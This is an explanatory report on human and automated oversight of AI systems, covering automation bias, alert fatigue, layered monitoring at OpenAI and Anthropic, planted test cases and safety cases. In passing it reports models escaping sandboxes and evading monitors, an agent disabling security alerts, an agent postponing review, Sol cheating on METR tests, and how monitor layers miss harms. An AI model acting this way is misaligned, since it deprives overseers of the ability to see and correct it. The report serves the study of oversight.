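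Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. This suggests that part of what researchers call automation bias is a general difficulty with judging advice, rather than a problem specific to machines.

Experience may protect people more in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on brain scans in which the AI sometimes marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with these false marks as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without the AI. With so few readers, this is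 weak evidence against the mammography result.

These false suggestions resemble Skitka's errors of commission. An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews looked for errors of omission. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they also looked at these cancers less often and for a shorter time when they had the prompts. The study was small, and its organisers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the eye movements support the view that people direct their attention elsewhere when a system flags nothing.

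A reader may also become more confident without having learned anything. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) recorded why trainee radiologists revised their assessments after seeing an AI result. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

AI can still be useful in the clinic. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual two readers, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screenings was no worse. Sánchez suggests that such systems help because they point to a particular spot, which a doctor can inspect quickly, so c in the calculation above is small.

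### Doctors and language models

A written diagnosis is harder to check than a mark on an image because checking it can take almost as much thought as making it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 50 physicians and GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on difficult written cases, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little from GPT-4, but they may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

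*AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews this literature, describes a more recent trial in which physicians diagnosed better with a language model than with conventional resources, whether the model gave the first opinion or the second (Everett et al., 2026). But physicians who worked with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested how errors in a language model's advice affect physicians' diagnoses. They published the protocol as *Trust or Verify?* (2025) and ran the trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained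 Physicians* reports that this group averaged 73.3% and the other group 84.9%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The gap is an average over all six cases, so if the groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians 16 questions each about skin conditions. For each question, the physicians wrote down an answer, saw a language model's answer with citations to medical sources, judged whether the citations supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where a physician was initially right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer.

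### Rejecting good advice

Physicians in the same experiment made more errors in the other direction. In 171 cases the physician was wrong at first and the model was right, and in 61 of these the physician did not adopt the model's answer. By comparison, physicians gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one in 17 cases. The totals differ mainly because the model was usually right when the two disagreed. Physicians rejected good advice and accepted bad advice at almost the same rate, a little over a third of the time.

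Chanda and colleagues collected three sets of ratings for 192 questions, and their figures imply that the model answered 87.5% of these correctly. Physicians using the model scored 82.6% across the whole experiment, so they might have done better by copying its answers. But a reviewer who copies every answer catches no errors, and so is useless as a safeguard.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named one form of this resistance in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They found that people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake tended to avoid it afterwards, even when it outperformed the human alternative. *Humans and Automation* uses the broader term "disuse" for neglecting helpful automation, and traces much of it to false alarms. False alarms also determine how many alerts a team can handle.

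Some combinations of people and AI outperform either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to outperform both when the human was better alone, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better alone. In one bird-identification task, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at telling when to overrule the machine.

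The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so their averages describe older systems. If the pattern holds, people will add less accuracy as AI overtakes them in more tasks. Gaube and colleagues list three goals for oversight: detecting errors, taking over when a system fails, and, the most demanding, having the person and the AI together outperform either alone. A reviewer who doesn't meet the third goal can still be useful. An average counts every mistake equally, but a hospital might accept a few more small mistakes to prevent one fatal error.

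### Training, explanations and practice

Teaching people about automation bias reduced their errors of commission but not their errors of omission in a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. The experiment compared several kinds of instruction among 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. The result makes sense, because a trained person can check an instruction from the machine but has nothing to prompt a check when the machine fails silently. Pairs did no better than individuals on either kind of error, so adding a second person is not a dependable substitute for training.

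A training course costs less than most other remedies, and under EU law, human overseers of high-risk AI are already expected to be aware of automation bias. In the trial in Pakistan, physicians were still susceptible to it after 20 hours of general AI training. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped them a little or not at all.

Explanations are popular, but they do not reliably help people catch an AI system's errors. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. Sánchez notes that many explanations are approximations that a separate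 method produces after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory accounts of the same prediction.

The citations in Chanda and colleagues' experiment were a useful clue to whether the model was right. It was right 93% of the time when most raters thought that at least one citation supported its answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. But when physicians thought that a citation supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they thought none did. The experiment did not compare the same answers with and without citations, and wrong answers that seem well supported may be more tempting even without them. Still, an explanation that makes every answer look sounder will not help a reviewer find the wrong ones.

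Forcing people to think before they accept advice has better evidence behind it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had about 200 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants least liked the designs that worked best, so a company that chooses its software by user satisfaction may well reject them.

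The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment also had to answer first, and they still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice at once, so it cannot show whether answering first reduced that number. The larger drawback of this remedy is the time it takes, because the reviewer has to do the whole task before looking at the machine's answer. Requiring this for every mammogram in the Swedish programme could use up much of the 44% saving in workload. It is easier to justify for a sample of cases, or for the few in which an error would be disastrous.

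Regular practice without the system is meant to counter the loss of skill. The World Economic Forum article recommends it, using the example of pilots who regularly fly without autopilot, but cites no trial in which it improved the detection of AI errors. Sánchez proposes measuring doctors' unassisted performance at intervals, and concedes that this also needs testing. Doctors who practise unaided on real patients could miss growths. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with detection software and in 40.4% without it. Using recorded examinations with known answers would avoid that risk, and would also show which doctors can still find what the software misses.

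## How many alerts people can review

Skill and practice help only if reviewers have time to use them. The more alerts arrive, the less time reviewers can spend on each, and when the harm is rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alerts.

### Precision and staffing

The precision of an alert is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. It depends on how common the problem is (b, the share of actions that are harmful), the detection rate (d, the share of harmful actions that trigger an alert) and the false alarm rate (f, the share of harmless actions that do). Out of all actions, the monitor correctly flags a share b × d and wrongly flags a share (1 − b) × f, so

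precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, 10 of which are harmful. If the company's monitor detects 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones, it will flag nine harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged actions that are harmful, is therefore about 0.9%.

If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the day's alerts take about 168 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. Since people work five days a week and agents work seven, the company would need about 30 reviewers. They would spend nearly 19 hours reading alerts for each harmful action they found.

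Catching more of the harmful actions barely changes this. A monitor that caught all ten would still have a precision of 1%. Cutting the false alarm rate by 90% would raise precision to about 8% and reduce the review work to 18 hours a day. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about nine in every million harmless actions.

The same monitor would have much higher precision where harm is more common. If 1 action in 1,000 were harmful, it would raise 900 true alerts and 999 false ones, a precision of 47%. Precision measured in a test full of attacks is therefore a poor guide to precision in ordinary use.

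### When alerts exceed capacity

If the company hires 15 reviewers instead of 21, they can read 720 alerts a day, leaving 289 unread. After a week, about 2,000 alerts are waiting. Reviewers who take the oldest first then open each alert almost three days late, and in that time an agent could have copied every record in a hospital.

Queues form even when a team has enough staff on average, because alerts come in bursts. In a standard queueing model, alerts arrive at random and reading times vary widely around an average of ten minutes. If a single reviewer is busy half the time, alerts wait ten minutes on average. At 90% busy the average wait is 90 minutes, and at 95% it is more than three hours. A team that must respond quickly therefore needs idle time, which may be hard to defend in a budget.

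The company could instead raise the monitor's alert threshold. Suppose this halves the false alarms but lowers the detection rate from 90% to 70%. The 15 reviewers can now keep up, but the monitor misses three harmful actions a day instead of one, and these misses don't appear in anyone's queue. The company could also shorten reviews. If 15 people share 1,009 alerts, they have about seven minutes for each, so every alert gets some attention, but reviewers may interpret the alerts less well.

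Reviewers may also start dismissing alerts by habit. At a precision of 0.9%, someone who dismisses every alert without reading it is right about 99% of the time. A manager who judged reviewers by speed and accuracy would rate this person highly.

### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals call this problem alarm fatigue. Clinicians get so used to constant alarms that they ignore them or turn them off. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2014) lists missed life-threatening heart rhythms among the results. Barbara Drew and her colleagues at UCSF stored the monitor data from five intensive care units for 31 days in March 2013.

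Drew's team counted more than 2.5 million alarms from hospital monitors for 461 patients in 77 beds, or more than 1,000 per bed per day, according to the interview with Drew, *Staggering Number of Hospital Monitors Leads to Alarm Fatigue*. Many appeared only as text on a screen, but 187 per bed per day were audible, about one every eight minutes. The team analysed nearly 13,000 alarms for irregular heart rhythms and found that 88% were false.

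A precision of 12% is more than ten times that of the monitor in the worked example, but was still low enough to cause problems. In another interview, *Hospital Workers Besieged By Alarms*, Drew says the alarms become background noise and that staff may silence them from the central station without checking the patient.

Unsuitable settings, failing electrodes and alerts about events that needed no action caused many of the unnecessary alarms, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Insights into the problem of alarm fatigue with physiologic monitor devices*, a US government summary of the study. A hospital can correct all of these before an alarm reaches a nurse, so more staff would not have been the obvious remedy. The figures come from one hospital, and they measure the burden of alarms much better than the consequences, since a count of alarms does not establish how many emergencies staff missed as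 a result.

### Approval prompts in coding agents

Approval prompts can produce a similar burden because little filtering happens before they reach the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and most of these actions were routine. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

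Users can have a high approval rate even if they review commands carefully. If only 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous command and nothing else would approve 99.9%. People also reject harmless commands that they don't want, so a rejection doesn't prove that a user was checking for danger.

Two users who each see 10,000 approval prompts, ten of them for dangerous commands, could both have an approval rate of 97%. One could reject all ten dangerous commands along with 290 harmless ones, while the other rejects 300 at random and most likely catches none of the dangerous ones.

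Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse. But a plan gives users more to disagree with than a single command does, and the comparison doesn't show how carefully they read the commands.

Users' settings are more revealing. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These users had stopped the interruptions, as the hospital staff did when they silenced alarms.

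Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and told them that it was evaluating them, but not on what. In each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

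This is much better evidence than the approval rate, because the experimenters knew which command was dangerous. It probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic also ran the study to support a product change it wanted to make. Even so, if careful owners of real code caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

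In auto mode, the agent asks for approval much less often. Auto mode blocks risky actions without consulting the user, and the agent usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### How OpenAI filters alerts

OpenAI uses several automated reviewers to screen cases before they reach people. In five months, an early version of its monitoring system for internal coding agents analysed tens of millions of sessions and raised only about 1,000 alerts that needed human review, or roughly seven a day, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (2026). Many of these alerts came from deliberate tests, and no session triggered the highest severity level. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI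 monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the system reviewed sessions only after they had ended, which delayed its alerts.

The October 2026 system has up to four layers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes what each layer examines and where its cases go.

| Layer | What it examines | What goes further |
|---|---|---|
| 0: small classifiers | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Anything concerning, plus a random 5% of the rest |
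| 1: AI reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Suspicious cases |
| 2: AI investigator | The wider history and purpose of the task; it can also run code | Cases that need more evidence, or alerts to people |
| 3: further automated investigation | Network logs, system records and earlier incidents | Alerts to people |

Some cases don't go through all four layers. The most advanced training runs and OpenAI's internal coding agents skip layer 0, so the AI reviewer checks all of their activity. Layer 3 covers only sensitive work such as training, evaluations and internal coding. For other work, the layer 2 investigator can alert people directly.

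High-priority alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert, if OpenAI has switched on paging for that kind of work. But an agent may have been misbehaving for some time before the initial alert. For training runs and internal coding, the AI reviewer reads the record when the agent finishes a turn or summarises its earlier work, and a single turn can be long. Diario TI reports that in the version METR and Redwood Research tested, an agent could postpone review indefinitely by continuing to act. OpenAI is now moving towards checking both kinds of work at least every 30 minutes.

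Fast alerts also don't guarantee that a run will stop quickly. In the September escape, a person soon began reviewing the alert, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* attributes the delay to a failed automatic stop, which left engineers to end the run by hand. The first five steps went well that day, but execution was much slower than one would expect from OpenAI's alert times.

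When customers use the models, OpenAI's human reviewers do not routinely receive flagged cases. The system can pause some conversations and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. This reduces OpenAI's workload partly by passing the reviews to customers, who need their own staff to do them.

Automated review requires extra computing power. OpenAI's new safety monitoring increased its use of computing power by about 20%, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026).

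### Fewer alerts, more unseen misses

A filter that removes false alarms usually removes some real ones too. Anthropic published figures for an early version of auto mode, in which a fast classifier flagged anything doubtful and a slower one reconsidered those flags.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

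The slower stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, along with about 11% of the correct ones. The miss rates are uncertain because Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions to test. With a sample this small, a measured rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate between roughly 10% and 30%.

At the company with a million actions a day, a filter with these effects would leave about 50 false alerts and eight real ones. The daily workload would fall from 168 hours to less than ten, and precision would rise to about 14%, but the company would miss two harmful actions a day instead of one.

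Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on how many alerts the team could read without it. The 15 reviewers had time for 71% of the unfiltered alerts, so on average they would reach 6.4 of the nine real ones. With the filter, they can read all eight real alerts that remain. A team of 21 could read every alert without the filter, so using it would make them miss one real alert a day. If the team can read all the remaining alerts, the filter helps whenever it keeps a larger share of the real alerts than the team would have read without it.

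When a case must pass every layer to reach a person, each layer can drop real cases that later layers cannot recover. If four layers each kept 95% of the real cases and their errors were unrelated, together they would keep only 81%. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's description of its system gave no detection rates, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for that system.

OpenAI's random 5% sample is a partial remedy because it gives the AI reviewer a chance to find what the small classifiers missed. In the worked example, such a sample would contain about 50,000 unflagged actions a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take more than 1,000 people, so only an automated reviewer could do it. If the monitor missed one harmful action a day, the sample would include one of them about every 20 days. The sample would therefore help estimate how much the monitor misses, but it would rarely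 stop a particular harm.

The sample also depends on the AI reviewer detecting what the classifiers missed, and both may miss the same things. Both stages of Anthropic's early system used the same text. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. A second reading could easily lead to the same mistake. OpenAI's layers use different evidence, including network logs, which should make shared errors less likely.

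People and automated checks can also miss the same dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the machine's, so the commands it missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too. Requiring approval from both a person and the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

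Alerts can also fail to reach people. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. The people who were supposed to receive those alerts would see much the same thing as on a day without problems.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

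Filtering reduces the number of cases that need a quick answer, but companies may still have to investigate many afterwards. Mills reported in *Scoop* (Axios, September 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which advanced models had behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included models escaping sandboxes, hijacking websites and trying to avoid monitors.

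The figure comes from unnamed sources and combines successful and unsuccessful attempts. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies, and some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it could not complete the task any other way. Mills's sources also point out that the companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. At a rate of 1.5%, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents.

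The number of incidents is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the models are, but it indicates how much work investigators have. Reviewing 20,000 incidents would occupy about 12 people for a year if each incident took an hour, and more than 90 people if each took a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

Deliberate tests make alerts harder to sort. An alert about an escape attempt in a test can be accurate and still need no response, as was true of some of the hospital alarms. But if the company discounts every alert from a test, it may miss a test that gets out of control, as OpenAI's did in July.

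### Testing reviewers with planted cases

Companies often measure reviewers by their override rate, the share of a system's outputs that they reject. A low or falling rate can mean that the system is good or has improved, but it can also mean that reviewers are tired or that nobody is checking. A high rate doesn't guarantee that reviewers are catching errors, since the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment rejected correct advice about a third of the time. If a manager sets a minimum override rate, reviewers can meet it by rejecting harmless outputs.

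An override rate is still useful for comparisons. If two reviewers receive randomly assigned cases and one rejects ten times as many as the other, the manager has a reason to investigate. To find out which reviewer is right, the manager needs cases with known answers.

An airport baggage screener may never see a real bomb, so nobody can judge the screener by the number of bombs found. Software therefore inserts an image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray picture of an ordinary bag. If the screener flags the bag, the software reveals that the threat was artificial, and otherwise it records a miss. The share of planted threats that screeners find estimates their detection rate.

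Anthropic's experiment used the same idea, with one planted command per tester. An alert team could plant cases continuously. If the company in the worked example added ten planted cases a day to its 1,009 alerts, its workload would grow by about 1%. After ten days it would have 100 results, enough to estimate the team's detection rate to within about ten percentage points. Judging an individual reviewer takes longer. A reviewer who catches 18 out of 20 planted cases scores 90%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

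Where the company plants a test case determines which steps it tests. A false record placed directly in the queue tests whether reviewers notice it and interpret it correctly. A simulated data theft by an agent also tests whether the monitor covers that part of the system, whether it raises an alert and whether the alert arrives. Such a test could have revealed that OpenAI's agent had disabled notifications. Testing the decision and its execution requires a drill in which staff actually stop a system that the company can tolerate interrupting.

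OpenAI tests its automated monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts, according to Diario TI. OpenAI also uses AI agents to provoke failures in its models, partly to check whether its safeguards would detect and contain those failures. Organisations could use similar material to test the people who receive the alerts.

Planted cases make real-looking threats more common, which may keep reviewers more alert than usual. An occasional test could therefore overstate their usual performance. A permanent programme would avoid this problem because planted cases would be part of reviewers' normal work. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes, particularly if the same person writes them all.

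A more serious limitation is that planted alerts can test only for cases someone has thought of. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI could have planted a stolen password or a network scan among its alerts, and its responders might well have caught both, as they caught the real scan of 27 June. But a test designer could not have tested them on agents in separate environments working together without first imagining that this might happen.

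## Deciding what a test result or warning means

Unlike a planted alert, a real alert or a test score usually has no known answer. To draw a conclusion from either, people need assumptions about what produced it, a threshold to compare it with, and a rule for doubtful cases. Suppose the hospital's monitor shows that the agent sent 40 gigabytes to outside addresses overnight, and the hospital investigates anything above 30, not counting the nightly backup. If nobody on duty knows whether the 40 gigabytes include the backup, the hospital needs a rule on whether to stop the agent while someone finds out, because careful people can agree on the figure and still disagree about what to do.

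### One model and three scores

METR faced a problem of this kind in June 2026, when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, the length refers to how long a person would need, not how long the model runs. METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

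P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its trial submissions to learn what a hidden set of tests contained. Sol's estimated horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts.

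| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer, the lowest estimate is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

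A scoring rule can make this much difference because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a moderate change in the rate produces a very large change in the horizon. In an invented example, a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards the cheating attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. If β is 0.5, the formula gives horizons of about 3, 16 and 87 hours.

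The right rule for scoring cheating depends on what the tester wants to know, so more analysis of the same runs could not settle it. Someone who wants to know whether Sol can complete long software projects has good reason to count cheating as failure, although Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Someone worried about models that get round restrictions may count a successful cheat as evidence of ability. Discarding the attempts would inflate the score if Sol cheated mostly on tasks it could not solve, and it also left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks.

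METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. Relying on this evidence was reasonable given what was available, but a trend is least useful for recognising a model that departs from it, and the benchmark scores came from the company under review.

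METR also had to interpret the cheating. It was partly reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported overt misconduct, since this suggested that the company would notice worse tendencies too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. It also listed OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal deployments as a good sign. On 26 June, the date of METR's post, agents gained administrator rights over OpenAI's package service during an evaluation that the reasoning monitors did not cover. Catching some misconduct is much weaker evidence about the places a company does not monitor than about those it does.

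### Who has to prove what

When a test result remains doubtful, the conclusion depends on who has the burden of proof. A company could adopt a rule of restricting a model only if there is evidence that it is dangerous, or of restricting it unless there is evidence that it is safe. Both rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, but a doubtful result leads to restrictions only under the second.

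Suppose 20 out of 100 new models have a dangerous ability. A test detects 70% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the others, so 6 dangerous models and 72 safe ones pass. The developers of all 78 can truthfully say that the test found no evidence of danger, although one in 13 of these models is dangerous. A developer that never ran the test could also say that it had no evidence of danger, but its model would have a one-in-five chance of being dangerous.

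Whether one in 13 is acceptable depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, H the harm it would do if it were dangerous and unrestricted, and C the cost of restricting it. If the restriction prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when

p × H > C

If H is 50 times C, the company should restrict the model whenever p is above 2%, so a model that passed this test would still need restrictions. If H is only five times C, the threshold is 20%, and a model that passed would not need them. Companies rarely know these values precisely, so they need to choose in advance what to do when in doubt.

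OpenAI made such a choice in August 2026 with Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the High threshold, and also during development for one that reaches Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at the Critical threshold in cybersecurity can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without guidance at each step. On 7 August, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had this ability.

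OpenAI had not shown that Astra was dangerous, but it slowed the model's development and increased testing and security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after further evaluations, the company said it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. If it had waited for that conclusion before acting, it might have continued for another 25 days with weaker safeguards. In June, by contrast, METR had placed Sol below a Critical threshold despite an unreliable measurement. The two judgements do not conflict, because the capabilities and the supporting evidence differed, but neither judgement followed from the available measurements alone.

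OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts also puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, after the August assessment, the company extended the rule to all use of Astra with tools. If the rule had applied in June, responders could have let the run continue only by showing that the alert was false.

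A "cannot rule out" rule is difficult to apply mainly because few tests could ever rule out a dangerous ability in a very capable model. A company that doesn't specify what evidence would be enough may keep every model under restriction, or quietly drop the rule when the delays become too expensive. Help Net Security reports that meeting the higher security standards had already caused significant costs and delays in OpenAI's research.

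### What a safety case contains

A safety case makes the burden of proof explicit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The main claim for the hospital's agent might be that it can maintain the servers overnight without an unacceptable risk of leaking patient records.

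The hospital would first have to define the system, including the servers it can access and the people who watch it. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, warns that a boundary drawn too narrowly leaves out risks the designer is responsible for, while one drawn too widely makes the designer answer for risks it can't control. The safety case must also state the conditions in which its claim holds, since a claim about supervised maintenance at one hospital would not cover an unsupervised agent at ten hospitals.

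The argument then divides the main claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. One claim might be that the agent cannot open patient records, supported by tests of its permissions. Another might be that night staff can stop it within two minutes, supported by drills. The case should also list known reasons for doubt, which safety engineers call defeaters, and how the hospital has dealt with them. It also needs limits on how long it remains valid, because an update to the agent could undermine the argument.

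*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a developer's central argument can be that a model is not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. For a more capable model, the developer could argue that its safeguards are effective or that the model will not use its dangerous abilities. An argument about capability can rely largely on tests of the model, but an argument about safeguards also has to cover the people who operate them.

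### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. The conclusion follows from two main premises. First, to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. Second, tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

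*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the case by six outside reviewers. They came from a governance research programme, a university and a non-profit, and between them had expertise in safety engineering, machine learning, AI evaluations and governance. Each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They first read the case and wrote down their doubts separately, to avoid influencing one another. They then made their own list of ways the model could cause harm, checked each step of the argument, and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment.

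On human oversight, the reviewers object to the first premise. DeepMind had assumed that ordinary oversight prevents employees from causing severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do, and that a model under comparable oversight would need the same skill. The reviewers find little support for this beyond a short analogy. As a counterexample, they cite the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty update from a security company crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Nobody had to hide anything, because the update went through a trusted channel and the ordinary checks failed.

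The reviewers also cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after software it had deployed sent millions of mistaken orders in 45 minutes. This example is weaker because their own threshold for severe financial harm is $1 billion. Both cases were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that a model deliberately causing harm would have more to hide. But the model would need to hide its intentions only once if a single accepted change is enough to cause the harm.

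Barrett and colleagues add that an AI system is harder to supervise than an employee because it can work faster and on a larger scale, many copies can make the same mistake, and it may produce more than people can review. Reviewers are also subject to automation bias and alert fatigue. DeepMind's paper did not specify what oversight its employees would provide, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind alone or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

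Another counter-case is the reviewers' argument that product assurance, their term for evidence about the model itself, such as test scores, cannot justify deploying a system capable of severe harm unless the developer also provides evidence about its processes and organisation. They point to aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where product testing alone is not considered enough. OpenAI's experience in July fits their argument, because testing a monitor's accuracy would not have revealed that nobody had switched it on for the evaluation. However, practice in older industries does not show which organisational checks would predict accidents at an AI company.

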